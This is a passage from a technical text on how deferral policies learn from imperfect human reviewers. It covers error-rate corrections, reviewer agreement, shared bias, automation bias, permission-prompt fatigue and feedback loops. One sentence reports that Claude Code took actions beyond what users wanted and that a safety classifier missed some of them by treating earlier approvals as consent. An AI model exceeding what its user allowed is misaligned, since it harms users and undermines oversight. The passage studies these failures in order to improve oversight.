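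This works because the measured error rate is then exactly the share of cases that a review would improve. In general, if reviewers who reject a wrong answer always supply the right one, deferring reduces the error rate by

(1 − b)(1 − h) − a·h.

The measured error rate has the same two terms, but with a plus sign between them. When a reviewer overturns a right answer, the outcome gets worse, but the policy counts the change as a corrected error. The measured rate therefore overstates the benefit of review by 2a·h. With the over-strict reviewers, the measured rate is 0.2775 and the true benefit is 0.0225.

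An organisation can therefore learn more from checking a sample of overturned answers than from looking for missed errors, as long as the people who give the feedback also handle the deferred cases. If different people do the two jobs, the organisation needs to know how many errors each group misses.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b are known, the policy can recover the true error rate:

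true error rate = (measured error rate − a)/(1 − a − b).

For the misrecorded results, this gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20. Equivalently, the policy could compare the measured rate with 0.30 instead of 0.25.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.80 magnifies the random variation in the measured rate, which the misrecording has already increased. The policy therefore needs about 1.9 times as many reviews to match the precision of perfect records. If 30% of results were recorded the wrong way round, it would need about nine times as many, and at 50% the records would contain no information about the model.

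Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The denominator, 1 − a − b, is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. When it is small, the corrected estimate becomes unstable and its margin of error can grow sharply.

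The error rates a and b are also estimates. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automated classifier to look for security flaws in "skills", add-ons for AI agents, and the classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a separate check of 200 skills, it flagged 52 of the 63 that had flaws and cleared 129 of the 137 that didn't. The corrected figure is 26.5%, but because the check was small, uncertainty in the two error rates alone leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way. If these were a model's wrong answers and the threshold for deferring were 25%, the corrected estimate would be too uncertain to determine whether to defer. Only more cases with known answers would reduce this margin, because ordinary reviews, even thousands of them, don't improve the estimates of a and b.

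A measured rate can also be correct when many of the individual labels are wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a language model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who missed wrong answers and rejected correct ones at the same rates would report the correct error rate on a test set in which 43% of the answers were wrong. At a confidence level where the model is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would report an error rate of 33%, and the policy would defer needlessly.

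The correction is useless if reviewers report no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a commercial AI agent in which an automated judge found no defects, while people confirmed 23 defects. When the measured rate is zero, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero or less, however many errors the judge misses. Only independent human checks could put a limit on the true rate.

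The formula also assumes that a and b are the same for every case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its analysis, which took error rates from 164 labelled pairs of items and applied them to 65,704 pairs. If a reviewer is strict about one kind of case and lenient about another, each kind needs a separate correction.

### How much reviewers disagree

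Professional reviewers can disagree widely about the same cases. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, asked four security analysts at a telecommunications company to review four sets of past alerts. The analysts made 13,798 decisions without seeing any model's score. Three of them reviewed the same set of 2,000 alerts, about half of which the company's analysts had earlier judged to be threats. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

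| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Threats escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 99.9% | 25% |
| A2 | 17.2% | 4.8% | 29% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 25.1% | 23% |

The three analysts escalated similar shares of the harmless alerts, so they differ almost entirely in how many threats they escalated. A4 escalated threats and harmless alerts at about the same rate, so A4's decisions contain almost no information about which alerts are threats. Youden's J for A4 is about 0.02, so the correction would multiply any random variation by about 60. A2 was more likely to escalate a harmless alert than a threat.

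These figures don't prove that A2 and A4 were wrong, since the reference is itself a set of analysts' judgments. The analysts could also mark an alert as needing more information, which did not count as escalating it. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, so if one session covered the whole set, the analysts had less than a second and a half per alert and may have judged similar alerts in bulk.

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

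κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each decided at random at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. For the three analysts, the average was −0.021. On two of the other sets, where an algorithm had selected the alerts, pairs of analysts reached 0.588 and 0.422.

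Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in the news that triggers cognitive biases, two annotators labeled 50 articles. They agreed on whether one kind of trigger was present in 45 of them (90%), but one annotator had marked it in only three articles and the other in only four. At those rates, they would have agreed on 87% of articles by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.23.

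The same study shows why the type of disagreement between reviewers matters. For another kind of trigger, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11, which suggests that they used different thresholds. A policy can adjust for a reviewer whose threshold is consistently too high or too low, once the right threshold is known. Random disagreement is harder to correct because it leaves less information to recover.

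### Estimating reliability from overlapping reviews

If several people review the same cases independently, their agreement can show how accurate each of them is, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose each reviewer i is right with probability r_i on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is right, and their errors are independent. Let s_i = 2r_i − 1, which is 0 for a reviewer who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

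2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = s_i·s_j.

With three reviewers, there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first reviewer, s² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so s is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The second and third reviewers have accuracies of 80% and 70%. Two reviewers would not be enough, because there would be only one equation for two unknowns, and it could not be used to tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

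The equations have a second solution, in which the three accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. To rule it out, the organisation has to assume that its reviewers are better than chance.

The 1979 Dawid–Skene method extends this idea to any number of reviewers and answers. It estimates a confusion matrix for each reviewer, a table of how often the reviewer gives each answer when a particular answer is right. For yes-or-no questions, the matrix contains that reviewer's a and b. The method alternates between estimating the right answers, giving more weight to reliable reviewers, and re-estimating each reviewer's reliability from those answers.

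*STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems from conflicting human judgments, also uses confusion matrices, and its stated limitations apply to deferral too. The estimates are unstable if there are few reviewers or few overlapping reviews. In the running example, each extra review of the same case costs another 0.25, so an organisation would normally send only a sample of cases to several people. Using a single matrix per reviewer also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy stays constant. One annotator studied by Mou and colleagues was nearly perfect on the first 120 or so of 200 images, then got sharply worse, so the average accuracy for the session is too low for the early images and too high for the later ones.

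### When reviewers share a bias

The most serious assumption is that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose three reviewers learned the same outdated guideline, which applies to 15% of cases. Each gives the wrong answer on 95% of those cases and the right answer on 95% of the rest. Apart from the guideline, their mistakes are unrelated.

Any two of these reviewers agree on 90.5% of cases, so the equations above give an estimated accuracy of 95% for each reviewer, but their true accuracy is 81.5%. A policy that uses the estimate sets the deferral threshold at 70% instead of the correct 56.5%. If the model is right 65% of the time, the policy defers, with an expected loss of 0.435 per case, when accepting the model's answer would reduce the loss to 0.35. Collecting more overlapping reviews would leave the estimate near 95%.

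*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can affect a system that learns from experts. Its main application is a child-protection hotline, where one worker usually decides whether a call needs an investigation, so the method has to infer where workers would agree. It trains a model on the workers' decisions and selects the calls where the model predicts the decision with at least 95% confidence. It then checks that each prediction does not depend on just one or two workers. For calls that pass both tests, it treats the workers' decision as the right answer. For the others, it uses the recorded outcome.

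An earlier version, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), explains the appeal. If workers always screen out a certain kind of call, nobody observes what an investigation would have found, so their decision is the only evidence available. For the same reason, no outcome can expose a mistake they all make. The paper left shared misconceptions to future work.

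The 2021 paper tested them in a simulation that used the vital signs of real emergency patients and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. A system trained only on recorded outcomes had an AUROC of 0.795, the same measure used in the chest X-ray test.

| Bias among the simulated experts | AUROC when the system also learns from experts |
|---|---|
| Half of them deny priority to all women | 0.816 |
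| All of them deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.807 |
| One expert assesses 95% of the women and denies priority to all of them | 0.801 |
| All of them deny priority to all women | 0.602 |

The method withstood large biases as long as experts applied them inconsistently or only some experts held them, because the system found no consensus to copy. It failed when every expert made the same mistake every time, because the decisions looked like expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues state that decisions alone are not enough to tell whether a shared belief is correct.

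They suggest checking, as a warning sign, how much learning from the experts changes the gap between the system's selection rates for women and men. That gap changed by 59 percentage points in the simulation where the method failed. It also changed by 10 to 21 points in the others, where the method did not reduce overall accuracy, so a large change is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias. Checking for bias requires an outside reference, either knowledge of the field or outcomes for some of the cases that experts would normally turn away.

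### What a second opinion can catch

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion even when the bias is only partly shared. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two judges who assess the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of these claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

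p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one judge accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept 0.5% of false claims, so their disagreements expose 90% of the second judge's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they both accept about 2.5%, and their disagreements expose only about half of those mistakes.

Choosing judges from different backgrounds may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea on 15 language models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between judges also mattered, so a more independent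 judge was not always more useful. The study did not test people, but the formula applies to them as well.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each judge pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A judge who accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and two judges who do so share an error. An organisation could test reviewers similarly by asking about the same case in two opposite forms on different days. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because a judge who accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. A shared guideline would tend to produce mistakes of that kind.

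### When another review adds nothing

If reviewers may share a bias, a policy should gain less confidence from their repeated agreement than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers approve right answers 90% of the time. Half of wrong answers contain an ordinary mistake, and reviewers approve these 30% of the time. The other half fit a shared misconception, and reviewers approve these 90% of the time. On average, reviewers approve wrong answers 60% of the time.

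A policy that treats approvals as independent multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for each one. After ten approvals, it calculates a probability above 99% that the answer is right. But the approvals only rule out an ordinary mistake. People are just as likely to approve an answer that fits the misconception as one that is right, so the correct probability never rises above 0.70/0.85, or about 82%, however many people approve.

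Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, call this problem aliasing and prove that a method which assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method, also called JABER, tracks each possible combination of a right or wrong label and an active or inactive bias. It plans several steps ahead when choosing whether to accept the label, have someone inspect it, request a fresh label, send the case to a final arbiter or leave it unresolved. A fresh label can help where another inspection cannot, but only if the likely answers differ depending on whether the current label is right or is a wrong one that fits the shared bias. Someone with the same misconception will probably repeat the wrong answer.

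In simulations where bias made inspections unreliable, JABER reduced the total cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked the label and the bias separately. Planning further ahead had a larger effect, reducing the cost by an average of 10.05% compared with looking only one step ahead. An organisation using JABER must specify beforehand how common the shared bias is and how reviewers behave under it, and it could estimate these only from cases whose right answers it knows.

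### Bias that depends on the case

The same reviewer can be reliable on one kind of case and unreliable on another. When analyst A2 reviewed a set of alerts selected by an algorithm, every alert A2 escalated was a threat. In the shared set of 2,000 alerts, only 14% of those A2 escalated were threats. A single reliability score for A2 would have been wrong for both sets.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies a bandit that receives feedback from several evaluators. Each evaluator's score for an action is the true reward plus random noise and a bias that depends on the case and the action. For example, an evaluator may be honest about arithmetic but tell users what they want to hear about politics.

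They argue that no algorithm can overcome this using the evaluators' scores alone. Suppose that for some type of case, three of ten evaluators rate action A higher, three rate action B higher, and four rate them equally. A is the better action if the first three are honest, and B is better if the second three are. The scores are identical either way, so an algorithm that uses only scores must do badly in one of the two situations. Taking a majority vote or a median doesn't help, and neither does collecting more scores.

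The two situations in the published proof would produce different scores, because the evaluators all agree in one but not in the other. The example above avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. According to the theorem, an algorithm without outside information can lose at least a quarter of the difference in reward between the two actions on each disputed case. With a difference of 0.15 and 1,000 disputed cases, that is a regret of at least 37.5, and it grows in proportion to the number of cases.

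The missing information can come from occasional audits that show whether the chosen action was really good. Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses them as follows:

1. For each new case, it estimates how far to trust each evaluator on cases of that kind.
2. It chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound and collects every evaluator's score.
3. With a small probability, it audits the action and adjusts its trust in each evaluator according to whether their score matched the audit.
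4. It updates its estimate of the action's reward, giving each score a weight equal to its trust in the evaluator.

Trusting a biased evaluator is worse than distrusting an honest one. Misplaced trust leaves an error in the reward estimate that more data won't remove, whereas misplaced distrust only discards useful scores and slows learning. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

√(T·v/p) + d√T + εT,

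up to logarithmic factors, where p is the probability of an audit, d is the number of features and v measures how complicated the evaluators' pattern of bias is. Auditing a quarter as often doubles the first term. The last term allows for small biases, up to a size ε, that the algorithm tolerates and never corrects.

The test used ten simulated evaluators. Two were honest, five gave every action a score close to 1, and three were honest on half the cases but reversed their scores on the other half. On the cases with reversed scores, an action with true reward R gets an average score of about 0.8 − 0.1R, so the best action gets the lowest average. An ordinary bandit that relied on the average kept accumulating regret, and one that used the median did worse. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100. Auditing about 5% of cases was enough for the algorithm to learn which evaluators were reliable,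 but auditing less than about 1% was not.

Real reviewers' biases may be harder to learn than simulated ones. In the simulation, a straight boundary separated the cases on which an evaluator was honest from the rest, and the algorithm looks for this kind of pattern. The simulated biases also stayed fixed, whereas a real reviewer's bias may grow with the system's past choices. Rare kinds of case also receive few audits. If a bias affects 1% of cases and the policy audits 5% of all cases, only one case in 2,000 gets an audit that could expose the bias.

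### Learning from biased substitutes for the true result

When true results are scarce, a policy can supplement them with estimates that are easier to obtain. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that sends each question to one of several language models. The router receives the true reward only for the model it chose. For some of the others, it receives a surrogate reward predicted by a separate system trained on past data. Each surrogate is the true expected reward plus a fixed bias for that language model, plus noise.

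Their first algorithm, CABS-C, estimates each model's bias as the average difference between its surrogate rewards and the router's predictions. It subtracts this bias from the surrogates, then trains on them together with the true rewards. If the noise is small and each round supplies surrogates for m other models, the regret bound shrinks by a factor of √(m + 1). Larger errors in the surrogates can cancel this gain.

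A second algorithm, CABS-D, runs CABS-C alongside an ordinary bandit that uses only true rewards, and gradually gives more weight to whichever has the lower estimated loss. Its regret bound is of the same order as the better of the two algorithms' bounds, up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the average reward, net of the models' costs, for the linear version of each algorithm. LinUCB uses only true rewards.

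| Questions and weight on cost | LinUCB | CABS-C | CABS-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT, low | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| SPROUT, medium | 0.656 | 0.602 | 0.663 |
| SPROUT, high | 0.611 | 0.541 | 0.627 |
| RouterBench, low | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.675 |
| RouterBench, medium | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.582 |
| RouterBench, high | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.547 |

CABS-C did worse than LinUCB in five of the six comparisons, even though it had more information and tried to remove the bias. The surrogates may not be the only reason, because the two methods also explore differently. CABS-D did best in all six. A deferral policy could follow CABS-D's design by keeping quick human ratings separate from confirmed outcomes and relying on the ratings only while they improve decisions.

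The correction in CABS-C removes only a constant bias. If a rater scores a model 0.1 too high on easy questions and 0.1 too low on hard ones, and both are equally common, the average bias is zero and the correction does nothing. Sridhar and colleagues found that the errors in their surrogates depended on the question. Response-Aware UCB, Montreuil and colleagues' method for correcting experts' forecasts, can adjust its corrections to the context, but it needs the true outcome on every round. CABS-C and CABS-D need one true reward per round. The medical policy in the running example has neither, because its only feedback is the reviewer's answer.

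## Feedback that the system itself influences

The biased reviewers in the earlier examples made the same errors whatever the system did. In practice, what a system shows people and how often it asks them can change the feedback they give. The policy then learns partly from its own effects on people, and collecting more feedback can make its estimates worse.

### When reviewers see the model's answer first

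A reviewer who starts from the model's answer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. They are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Either can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong answer that they would not have given themselves, and the policy then counts the model's answer as correct.

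The effect can be large even among professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap exists because right suggestions helped, so the harm from wrong ones is smaller than the gap.

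Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to sway. They first made their own estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off, and in 38 of those (about 7% of all assessments) they gave up a right judgment for a wrong one. The rate must be higher when the AI was wrong, because the 560 assessments also include cases where it was right. Making an estimate first may have protected these experts, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

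*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found weaker effects or none. The radiologists show that expertise doesn't fully protect against automation bias, but an organisation shouldn't assume that results from crowdworkers apply to its own specialists.

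How often people catch an AI's errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise.

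An error that reviewers miss counts as a right answer, so the kinds of error they miss most often inflate measured accuracy the most. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and reviewers never overturn a right answer. If all its errors are swapped digits, reviewers miss 18% of them and the measured accuracy is 75.4%, already above the 75% threshold. If all its errors concern the rules, reviewers miss 69% of them and the measured accuracy is 90.7%.

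When the review form required participants to enter the correct value after rejecting a figure, they accepted more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the accepted errors people would have avoided by working alone.

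*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions with a group that worked alone. The workers assigned themes to 200 quotes from community conversations, with five people per quote. Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen were also chosen by at least three of the five people. With suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

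The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against each group's majority labels. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. These themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the suggestions may have improved some labels. But a policy that used the second set would overestimate how often GPT-4 agrees with independent judgment.

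Overlapping reviews do not solve this problem if every reviewer sees the same suggestion. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Methods that estimate reviewers' accuracy from their agreement would therefore rate the reviewers as more reliable than before.

### Three rounds of updates

In the following example, such reviews lead a policy to stop sending any cases for review. Each round has 100 cases of each of three types, A, B and C. The model's accuracy stays fixed at 70% on A, 65% on B and 60% on C. The policy starts with 100 earlier reviews of each type, done by reviewers who did not see the model's answer and made no mistakes.

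From then on, reviewers see the model's answer first and catch half of its errors, a rate between the 31% and 77% that Beck and colleagues measured for different kinds of error. The reviewers never overturn a correct answer. After each round, the policy adds the new reviews to its records and accepts any type whose average has reached 75%. The example leaves out random variation.

| | Measured accuracy, A | Measured accuracy, B | Measured accuracy, C | Cases reviewed | Wrong answers that get through |
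|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 70% | 65% | 60% | 300 | 52.5 |
| Round 2 | 77.5% | 73.8% | 70% | 200 | 67.5 |
| Round 3 | 77.5% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 100 | 85 |
| Later rounds | 77.5% | 76.7% | 75% | 0 | 105 |

In round 1, reviewers confirm the 70 right answers of type A and also approve 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Type A's recorded accuracy becomes 155 out of 200, or 77.5%, so the policy stops deferring that type. It stops deferring type B after round 2 and type C after round 3. Average measured accuracy across the three types rises from 65% to 76.4%, while true accuracy stays at 65%. With nothing deferred, reviewers no longer check any answers, and twice as many wrong answers get through as in round 1.

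When reviewers are this careless, ending the reviews lowers the total loss. The 300 reviews in round 1 add 75 to the loss, and the 52.5 errors that get through bring it to 127.5. Without any reviews, the loss is 105. But if reviewers had continued to work without seeing the model's answer, they would have caught every error, and the total loss would have been 75. The model looks better in the policy's records, so those records give the organisation no reason to change how people review.

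A lower confidence bound delays this outcome but does not prevent it, because the bound allows for random error and these errors are systematic. If KL-PBD, the cautious algorithm from the review-queue experiments, received only these reviews, it would accept type A after about 470 of them and type C after about 2,000.

### When approval becomes a habit

People can also stop checking because the system asks so often. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure was 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do push back on some kinds of request.

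An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approvals from such reviewers contain very little information. Suppose 5% of commands are dangerous and reviewers approve every safe one. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, an approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 5% to 4.3%. If they catch 5%, the probability falls only to 4.8%. A policy that learns from approval history, as Hedwig does, could still treat 50 such approvals as strong evidence that the developer wants fewer check-ins.

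Inattention also makes each prompt less useful. If 1% of commands are dangerous and developers catch all of them, a prompt is justified when a dangerous command does at least 100 times as much harm as an interruption. If developers catch only 13.6% of them, the command has to do about 735 times as much harm, and if they catch 5%, 2,000 times as much.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic also used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

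The classifier also has trouble with past approvals. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the session, such as approval of a similar action, as consent.

Users also change how they oversee an agent over months of use. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

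Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's report puts more weight on how small the rise in interruptions is. Both readings fit the data. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains more actions, and interruptions per action may not have risen. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

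With this change, a deferral policy gradually stops receiving approvals, and interruptions become its main feedback. An interruption isn't always a complaint about the agent's judgment. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue on their own in 7%. A policy that counts every interruption as a refusal would therefore underestimate the agent.

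Self-reports also suggest that people become less careful as permission requests become familiar. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about these requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. These figures probably understate the problem, since people may not notice the habit or may not want to admit it.

### When approved answers become training labels

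An organisation can also use the reviewers' answers to retrain the model, which turns missed errors into training data. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of cases and reviewers who see its answers miss half of these errors. The labels are then wrong on 15% of cases, and each wrong label repeats the old model's answer. A new model that learns these labels perfectly will make the same errors.

Testing the new model on such labels doesn't expose the problem. The old model agrees with them on 85% of cases: the 70% it got right and the 15% that reviewers wrongly approved. A flawless new model would also agree with them on 85%, because that is how often the labels are right. If reviewers miss 69% of errors, as they did for the reporting rules, the old model scores 90.7% and the flawless one 79.3%, so the organisation would reject a perfect replacement.

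Medicine has a second form of contamination, in which the labels are accurate but the model has changed the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the warnings and prevent half of these cases, so only 30 patients deteriorate. In the records, 70 of the 100 warnings look like false alarms. A deferral policy that learns from these outcomes will underrate the model, and a model retrained on them may learn to classify such patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

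Adam, Chang and colleagues described this loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). Clinicians who act on an imperfect model change how common each outcome is in future data, which then train the next model. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), they warned that updates, though necessary to keep up with new conditions, can amplify a model's errors.

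*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses what happens when developers repeatedly refit a risk score without accounting for the treatment it triggers. The scores may settle at values that predict their own effect, or swing back and forth. In the example above, a refitted model might stop flagging the patients, doctors would stop treating them, more would deteriorate, and the next model would flag them again. Better model fitting does not solve this, and performance can get worse even as the fit improves.

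Later work has reached similar conclusions. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes simulations in which retraining at first helped a model adapt, then degraded its performance. One model can also distort the data used to train another. If doctors prevent sepsis because a model predicted it, they also prevent some deaths, so a later model that predicts death will learn from altered outcomes.

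*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce the contamination. However, the removed cases are mostly those that the model flagged. The remaining data come mainly from patients it did not flag, so they provide little evidence about whether its warnings are right.

The feedback loop can also run much faster, within a single labelling task. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested models that suggested labels for tweets and learned from each annotator's decisions. After an annotator had labelled 40 tweets, the personalised model's suggestions already differed from the original model's on at least ten. But one annotator accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, and the annotator who accepted the most had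 a model that stayed closer to the original. Updating a model on a person's labels can therefore amplify their bias, but it does not always make them less critical of its suggestions.

### When past choices change later ratings

Past choices can influence feedback even if nobody sees a suggestion, because people may come to prefer what they are used to. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies this in hiring, where people tend to favour candidates who resemble them and new hires later join the hiring committee. The more often a company hires from one group, the better that group's candidates look to the committee.

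In their model, each option i has a true average value μ_i that never changes, but the learner observes an average of

μ_i · f(share of past choices that went to option i),

where f is an unknown function that never decreases. The shares include some imaginary earlier choices, which represent the bias at the start. Regret depends on the true values, which the learner never sees.

Suppose two options have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, and f is an option's share of past choices. If the worse option has received two thirds of past choices, its average rating is 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27, while the better option's is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20. The worse option looks better whenever its share is above 60%. Choosing it again increases its share and therefore its rating, so the learner's mistaken choices produce ratings that seem to support them.

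Faw and colleagues simulated this example with UCB and two versions of EXP3, an algorithm that chooses at random but favours options that have done well. They did 60 runs of 20,000 rounds for each level of starting bias. When the starting bias strongly favoured the worse option, all three algorithms were more likely to choose that option in most rounds. Sometimes they chose it in most rounds even when the starting bias favoured the better one. Each wrong choice adds 0.2 to the regret, so a run that stays with the worse option accumulates nearly 4,000. Faw and colleagues also proved that, in a simple two-option case, UCB's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

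Given f, the learner could divide each rating by f to recover the true value on average. But like importance weighting, this would magnify the noise in ratings of rarely chosen options.

Faw and colleagues propose giving every option the same number of turns. The shares then become nearly equal, so the bias lowers all ratings by about the same factor and preserves their order. After each round of turns, the algorithm drops any option whose average is too far below the best, and the next round is longer and uses a stricter limit. With two options, the ratings in the example would be about 0.2 and 0.3, in the right order. This gap is half the true gap, so detecting it takes about four times as many observations.

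This method's regret grows only logarithmically, but the bound has a large constant, which includes a factor of 900 when there are two options and f equals the share. The bound holds only if the run is long and the starting bias isn't too strong.

A deferral policy could face this problem if, for example, support staff rated both the model's and the reviewers' answers and grew to like whichever they saw more often. Giving the two equal turns would then mean sending half of all comparable cases to reviewers until the difference was clear, which may be impossible when reviewers are scarce. The method also needs a rating whether the model or a reviewer answers, so it can't help a policy that learns only from reviews.

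Herding is a milder form of influence, in which people move their ratings towards earlier ratings that they can see. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects*, model a rating as

α · (past rating) + (1 − α) · (true value) + noise,

where α is the strength of the herding. Suppose an answer deserves 3 points out of 5, the first person gives it 5 by mistake, and everyone after that sees the average so far. With α = 0.5 and no noise, the average after 100 ratings is still 3.23. Without herding, it would be 3.02.

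This kind of herding slows learning but doesn't reverse it, because each new rating still moves the average towards the true value. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, TS-Conf, estimates α and the users' preferences together, then subtracts the influence of past ratings. Part of its regret bound is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so that part is ten times as large at α = 0.9 as with no herding. In experiments based on data from four recommendation platforms, TS-Conf had lower regret than standard algorithms that did not correct the ratings. It requires a record of which past rating each person saw. If it can't estimate α from the data, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

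Letting a second reviewer see the first one's decision may create the same effect. An organisation can correct for this later only if it records what each reviewer saw.

### When a system learns to win approval

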